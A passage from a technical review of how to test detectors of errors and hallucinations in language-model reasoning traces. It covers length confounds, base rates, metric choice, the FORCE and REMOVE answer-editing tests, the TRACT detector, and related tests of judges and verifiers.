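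In AgentHallu, annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated and 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. They worked from a language model's suggestions, which may have raised both figures. Agreement can be much lower in specialized work. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents in industrial maintenance and operations, reports agreement between judges of 0.456 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

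Final-answer labels avoid most of these disagreements and cost little. They suit a detector that only has to predict wrong answers, but they are a poor substitute for step labels. In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, reasoning models answered correctly in 40.8% of the MATH-500 traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure. How much the two kinds of label differ also depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues found that on AIME problems, gpt-oss rarely abandoned an error without using it, but on GPQA it did so much more often.

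### Length can stand in for detection

Even with accurate labels, a detector can score well by measuring length. *The Illusion of Progress* compared detectors with simple length counts, using labels from a judging model and five example answers in each prompt. These are average AUROCs over three sets of short-answer questions, in percent:

| Score | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 77.3 | 73.2 |
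| EigenScore | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| Perplexity | 78.4 | 63.5 |
| Length of one answer | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| Average length of several answers | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Variation in length across answers | 75.1 | 61.0 |

Semantic entropy beats the best length count by only about 2 points for each model. Much of what EigenScore measures may be length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length did less well in Santilli and colleagues' results, which suggests that its usefulness depends on the models and prompts, so it is worth measuring again on each new test set.

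Harder questions lead to longer reasoning traces and more wrong answers. Feng and colleagues found that longer traces are more often wrong even when the question stays the same.

The study generated 16 traces per question with each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. For each trace, it subtracted the question's average length from the trace's length and the question's average accuracy from the trace's accuracy, then measured the correlation between the two differences. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out, since they can't show whether correct and incorrect traces differ in length.

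Shorter traces were more accurate for most models on both sets. The relationship was clearest on hard mathematics problems, but on easy ones some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently than length did, so length may partly reflect failed attempts.

An example with two questions shows how difficulty alone can mislead a tester:

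| | Lengths of right traces (tokens) | Lengths of wrong traces (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 1,000 and 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Hard question | 12,000 | 11,000 and 13,000 |

Within each question, a wrong trace is longer than a right one in half of the pairs, so length has an AUROC of 50%. Pooling all six traces raises the AUROC to 67%, because most wrong traces come from the hard question.

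Expressions of doubt may mislead in the same way. Across Nyandwi and colleagues' text-only models, traces that expressed doubt were right 14 percentage points less often than other traces. The difference was close to zero when they compared eight traces of each question with one another, using the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems. The two comparisons cover different sets of models and questions, so question difficulty may not explain all of the change.

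Comparing traces from the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, but longer attempts still tend to be wrong more often. A tester can control for length too by comparing right traces only with wrong traces of similar length, for example within 10% of each other.

Length is still a legitimate signal if the only goal is to predict wrong answers. But measuring it takes almost no compute, so a detector that takes more has to improve on it. Length also can't show which step is wrong, and its relationship with errors may change when developers train a model to write shorter traces.

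### How the share of errors changes the metric

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, its AUROC is 93%. The table shows the effect of changing only the share of wrong steps.

| Wrong steps | AUROC | Precision | F1 | F1 if every step is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 14% | 93% | 57% | 66% | 25% |
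| 5% | 93% | 30% | 43% | 10% |
| 1% | 93% | 7% | 14% | 2% |

When 50% of steps are wrong, almost nine in ten alarms are correct. When only 1% are wrong, more than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the detector separates wrong steps from right ones just as well. F1 also rose along Lu and colleagues' traces as errors became more common, but mainly because recall rose, while precision stayed about the same.

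Test sets often contain more errors than real use would. In AgentHallu, 443 of the 693 runs (64%) are hallucinated, and flagging every run would give an F1 score of 78% for the hallucinated ones. A tester can estimate precision for a different share with

precision = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the expected share of errors, d is the share of errors that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that it flags. This works only if d and f stay the same in use. They may not if the test set was filtered, because filtering also changes which errors and which correct outputs it contains.

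### Choosing the metric

AUROC is useful for comparing detectors across test sets with different shares of errors, but the last row of the table shows that most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. Anyone planning to use a detector also needs to know how many errors it catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate, and its precision at the expected share of errors.

An F1 score needs an explanation of how it was calculated, because researchers use several methods. DeltaBench, for example, calculates F1 for each trace and averages the results, so a trace with one wrong section counts as much as a trace with eight. This method also has no natural value for a correct trace on which the detector raises no alarm, because precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. A test set with many correct traces therefore needs a separate measure of false alarms.

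The number of wrong traces in the test set limits how precise any of these figures can be. If the true AUROC is 80% and correct traces are plentiful, the measured AUROC can easily be off by 10 points with 30 independent wrong traces, and by 5 points with 100. Sixteen traces of the same question are not independent, so margins of error should be calculated by resampling whole questions.

### Controls for a sound test set

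Several inexpensive checks can reveal that a test set is easier than it looks:

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Score every trace by its length alone. | The result is close to the detector's. |
| Name the same position as the error in every trace. | This finds a large share of the errors. |
| Train a probe on the question alone. | It predicts step errors well before the model has written any. |
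| Train a simple classifier on the wording of the traces. | It does about as well as a probe on activations. |
| Compare right and wrong traces of the same question. | The detector's AUROC falls sharply. |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. | The average AUROC is above 50%. |
| Have people label a sample without seeing the answer or the detector's scores. | Their labels differ from the test set's in a consistent direction. |

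Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a wording baseline and shuffled labels, and doubted a detector's advantage over the baseline if it was less than 5 points. Shuffling exposes a mistake that the other checks miss, which is reading each score in whichever direction gives the higher AUROC, as Orgad and colleagues did in their transfer tests. When scores are read this way, even random labels average more than 50%. Shuffling can't detect a length or wording cue, because it breaks the connection between the cue and the label.

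The tester should also split training and test data by question. If traces of the same question appear in both, a probe can learn that the question is hard and use this to score the test traces without detecting any error in them. The test data should include successful traces in their natural proportion, or a random sample of them with the proportion recorded. Feng and colleagues' design of 16 traces per question is a good starting point, but the within-question comparison can use only questions with both right and wrong answers, so testing a strong model may require mostly difficult questions.

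## Testing whether a detector reads the reasoning or only the answer

A detector that receives a whole trace also receives its final answer. If the labels mark wrong answers, the detector can get a high AUROC from the answer alone, even if it ignores the reasoning. In May 2026, Zollicoffer and colleagues published two tests for this. Both edit the answer, leave the reasoning unchanged, and measure how well the detector still separates right traces from wrong ones.

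### The FORCE and REMOVE tests

FORCE replaces the final answer of every trace with the correct one, always in the same wording. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. The labels don't change, so a trace that originally reached a wrong answer still counts as wrong.

Suppose the faulty hay trace ended with the line "Final Answer: 35".

| Version | Reasoning | Last line | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
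| Original | 514 kg a week, so 35 bales | Final Answer: 35 | Wrong |
| FORCE | 514 kg a week, so 35 bales | Final Answer: 34 | Wrong |
| REMOVE | 514 kg a week, so 35 bales | None | Wrong |

Neither edit repairs the multiplication in step 6. A detector that recognizes this slip should therefore give all three versions about the same score.

Zollicoffer and colleagues used four question sets: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, puzzles about which person holds which object after a series of swaps, and questions from CausalT5K about whether causal claims are valid. Five models (Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon Nova Pro) each wrote ten traces per question, at temperature 0.3 with a 2,048-token limit. Eight detectors that need only the text, seven existing ones and a new one called TRACT, then scored the traces.

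The table averages the paper's AUROCs, in percent, over all 20 combinations of model and question set and over the five models on MATH-500.

| Detector | What it compares across samples | All, FORCE | All, REMOVE | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | Identical text | 50.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups of equivalent meaning | 50.0 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 66.6 |
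| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Embeddings of every pair | 52.6 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| RACE | Summaries and answers | 53.1 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 70.2 |
| Non-contradiction | Contradictions | 54.6 | 54.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Cosine similarity | Embeddings | 56.7 | 56.9 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of single tokens | 57.2 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| TRACT | Wording and step length | 67.2 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

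Individual results changed much more than these averages. With Gemma on the object puzzles, RACE scored 76.2% under FORCE and 54.7% under REMOVE. With Gemma on GPQA Diamond, it scored 24.3% under FORCE and 59.0% under REMOVE. An AUROC of 24.3% means RACE usually rated right traces as riskier than wrong ones, and with 198 questions this is too far below 50% to be chance. Semantic entropy scored exactly 50.0% under FORCE in all 20 combinations, but reached 79.7% under REMOVE with Nemotron on MATH-500.

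Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that many detectors depend on the answer and its presentation. They also revealed GPQA traces one step at a time and recorded how much each step changed each detector's score. The scores from RACE and exact-match repetition changed most when the answer appeared, those from the other existing detectors changed mainly near the start, and TRACT's changed throughout. This experiment shows where in the trace a score changes but not whether it changes in the right direction, since even a running word count would change at every step.

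### How much the tests prove

Semantic entropy must score 50.0% here because FORCE gives every sample the same answer. A detector that measures only agreement between answers then gives every question the same score, so every pair of a right and a wrong trace ties and counts as half a point. The result confirms that the detector used only the answers, as its design implied, but doesn't show that it is bad at predicting wrong answers.

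Wang, Su and colleagues define RACE's task as deciding whether the main answer contains a factual hallucination. Using the answer is legitimate for that task, so a low score under FORCE doesn't mean that RACE fails at it. But they also say that RACE can detect hallucinations when the sampled answers agree and the reasoning is flawed. FORCE bears directly on that claim because it makes all the answers agree.

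In RACE's own ablation, removing the answer-uncertainty signal lowered AUROC on HotpotQA by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. This small drop doesn't establish how much RACE depends on the answer, because the summariser still received the answer and could pass it on to the remaining signals. Editing the input, as FORCE and REMOVE do, is a better test than dropping part of the score.

Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of what a detector should do. They call hallucination "ultimately an *answer-level* property" and warn that a detector trained on whole traces may learn superficial stylistic patterns. Their method therefore uses the trace only to learn how stable the answer is. This is reasonable for deciding whether to show an answer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which step to check.

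FORCE also introduces a new clue, because the final answer now contradicts the reasoning in wrong traces but not in right ones. In the hay example, a detector could detect the mismatch between 35 and 34 without checking any of the reasoning. One of RACE's signals measures how hard it is to predict the answers from the main summary, so this mismatch may have helped RACE on the object puzzles. It can't explain the 24.3% on GPQA, where RACE ranked traces the wrong way round. The paper doesn't report RACE's four signals separately, so the cause is unknown.

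REMOVE can miss an answer because it searches for phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "The answer is". It would leave "The farmer must buy 35 bales" in place. In mathematical traces, the result often appears in the last line of working, and agreement on that line could account for some of semantic entropy's 79.7%.

Finally, both tests use final-answer labels to judge whether a detector assesses reasoning, which works only where right answers and sound reasoning go together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that they almost always did on MATH-500, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison of the solutions with reference solutions. Nyandwi and colleagues, who defined failure more loosely, got very different results on the same problems. The labels are probably weaker still on GPQA and CausalT5K, where a model chooses from only three or four answers and can be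 right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick the better of two responses, it made the right choice but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time.

### TRACT, a detector based on wording

Zollicoffer and colleagues built TRACT on the idea that correct traces settle while incorrect ones wander. TRACT deletes the steps that state the answer, then computes eleven simple statistics from the ten traces.

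| Group | Raises the risk score | Lowers the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Questions, wordy steps, steps no longer than the one before | |
| Structure | Hedging that increases, step lengths that become more uneven, one sample with very many steps | Colons, a single long step |
| Content | Samples that share few words at the midpoint or the end, names repeated from one step to the next | |

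TRACT needs no training on labels. It puts each statistic on a common scale and adds them with equal weights, but the coherence and content groups count less when steps have close to 28 words. The reason is that a question may signal confusion in terse working and careful explanation in prose. With an average of w words per step, the two groups are multiplied by

1 − exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

This is 0 at 28 words, 0.63 at 18 and 0.98 at 8. The formula is symmetrical, so the value is also 0.63 at 38 words and 0.98 at 48. The statistics that supposedly mislead in wordy prose therefore count almost fully again when the prose is even wordier.

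TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. Its results vary a good deal between models. These are its AUROCs in percent. On the object puzzles, they were the same in all three versions.

| Model | Object puzzles | GPQA, original | GPQA, FORCE | GPQA, REMOVE | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
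| Gemma-3-27B | 77.0 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 83.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.6 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 60.4 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron-30B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| Nova Pro | 44.6 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

Much of TRACT's stability comes from how it prepares the text. FORCE edits the answer and REMOVE deletes it, but TRACT first discards the steps where both edits normally happen. In 12 of the 20 combinations, its FORCE and REMOVE scores are identical to two decimal places. Any detector would become more stable if it deleted the same steps first, even one that didn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

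One exception is gpt-oss on MATH-500, where TRACT scored 81.3% on the original traces but only 69.4% under FORCE and 69.7% under REMOVE. The most likely explanation is that TRACT's filter missed some answer steps, so part of the 81.3% came from the answer. The content group alone averaged 80.3% on MATH-500, about the same as all eleven statistics together. That group mostly measures whether samples use the same words, including in the last remaining step, so TRACT is partly another agreement detector and is likely to miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

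Adding the answer back improves TRACT. Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with exact-match repetition, using a small regression trained on labels and the original traces. Average AUROC over the 20 combinations rose from 69.6% to 79.1%, and 19 of them improved. The regression could also reverse a score that tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong, as TRACT's did for Nova Pro on the object puzzles, so not all of the gain comes from the extra information. Still, the answer is a useful signal for anyone who only wants to predict wrong answers.

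### Why wording can't show that a step is valid

TRACT compares the vocabulary of two steps by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both, then subtracting the result from 1. Take three steps from different hay traces:

- "They eat 504 kg a week."
- "They eat 514 kg a week."
- "The weekly hay comes to 504 kg."

The distance is 0.29 between the two steps that contradict each other and 0.82 between the two that agree on 504 kg. TRACT would therefore treat a harmless difference in phrasing as a much stronger warning than a wrong number. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that TRACT doesn't verify steps, and that passing FORCE and REMOVE is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a detector assesses reasoning.

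The wording of a reasoning trace carries some information about errors. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, on 4,428 mathematics problems and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Words such as "guess" and "stuck" were associated with wrong answers. But the share of sentences containing a hedge was only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.14 on the mathematics problems and −0.10 and −0.04 on the exam questions. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that tentative words, such as "might" and "could", were more common in incorrect reasoning.

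Hedging is a weak signal of error in short answers too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people label the hedging in answers from five open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 56%, and 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. TRACT's better results probably come more from comparing ten samples than from hedging.

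### Similar tests on judges and verifiers

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Zollicoffer and colleagues, but other researchers have run related experiments on models that judge answers or solutions.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran the reverse of REMOVE by showing judges an answer alone, then the same answer with its reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers to 500 questions from Google searches and got 23% right. The table converts the paper's figures into shares of the wrong and the right answers.

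| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only (%) | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning (%) | Right answers rejected, answer only (%) | Right answers rejected, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 92 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

Seeing the reasoning made the weaker judges more lenient. Tu and colleagues say that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's verdicts matched the reference more often with it (84%, up from 76%), but most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise this figure just by rejecting more of them. The average of Claude's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers fell from 81% without the reasoning to 74% with it. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the same average rose from 73% to 76%, a small but real improvement.

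Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. A judge with access to the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily check it.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of the input to verifiers that choose among several solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork verifier chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama verifier chose among 8 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

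| Input to the verifier | Skywork, 7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps deleted | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps deleted | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 64.7 | 23.2 |

The Skywork model's advantage almost disappeared without the second half of the steps, while the Llama verifier kept more than half of its advantage. This suggests that the Skywork model relies heavily on how a solution ends. But the second half contains reasoning as well as the answer, so REMOVE would be a cleaner test.

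Xu and colleagues put more weight on the small effect of deleting the question, and conclude that these verifiers check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. That is plausible, but a solution often restates the important parts of its question, and a verifier can check much of the arithmetic without seeing the question.

Training may explain part of this behaviour. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first serious error, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. Process reward models may then learn to reward steps that are fluent and locally plausible. Some models also give low scores to final steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* attributes this to a shift from judging the process to judging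 the outcome, and recommends testing step scores directly.

### Running the tests on a new detector

1. Sample the traces, label their original answers, and compute the detector's AUROC on the unedited text.
2. Make a FORCE copy. Put the correct answer on every trace in the same wording, including the traces that were already right.
3. Make a REMOVE copy. Delete the announcement, then search the remaining text for the answer and report how many traces still state it.
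4. Score both copies without retraining the detector or reversing its scores.
5. Compare each AUROC with the one from step 1, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions.

Probes need an extra precaution because editing the last line doesn't change the activations before it. A probe that uses only those activations will pass both tests automatically, even if it has only learned to recognize hard questions.

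There are four possible outcomes. An AUROC well below 50% counts as a fall, because nobody using the detector would know to reverse it.

| FORCE | REMOVE | Likely explanation | Similar result (FORCE, REMOVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The detector doesn't need the announced answer. It may use the reasoning, its wording or its length. | TRACT, Gemma, GPQA (74%, 74%) |
| Falls | Holds | The detector follows the answer if there is one, but finds a signal in the remaining text, possibly a restated answer. | Semantic entropy, Nemotron, MATH-500 (50%, 80%) |
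| Holds | Falls | The detector needs an answer, perhaps to compare it with the reasoning. | RACE, Gemma, object puzzles (76%, 55%) |
| Falls | Falls | The detector depends on the original answer. | Exact-match repetition, Gemma, GPQA (50%, 50%) |

The examples other than TRACT are provisional because the paper's tables give AUROCs on original traces only for TRACT, alone and combined with other detectors.

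Three further edits help to explain a good result:

- Put the same wrong answer on every trace, choosing one that no trace reached. Every trace now contradicts its last line, so a detector that did well under FORCE by spotting the mismatch should lose its advantage.
- Add expressions of doubt to sound steps. The risk score shouldn't rise.
- Change one number in a sound step, for example 504 to 514, and leave the wording alone. The risk score should rise. FORCE and REMOVE check only that a detector ignores what it ought to ignore, whereas this edit checks that it notices an actual error.
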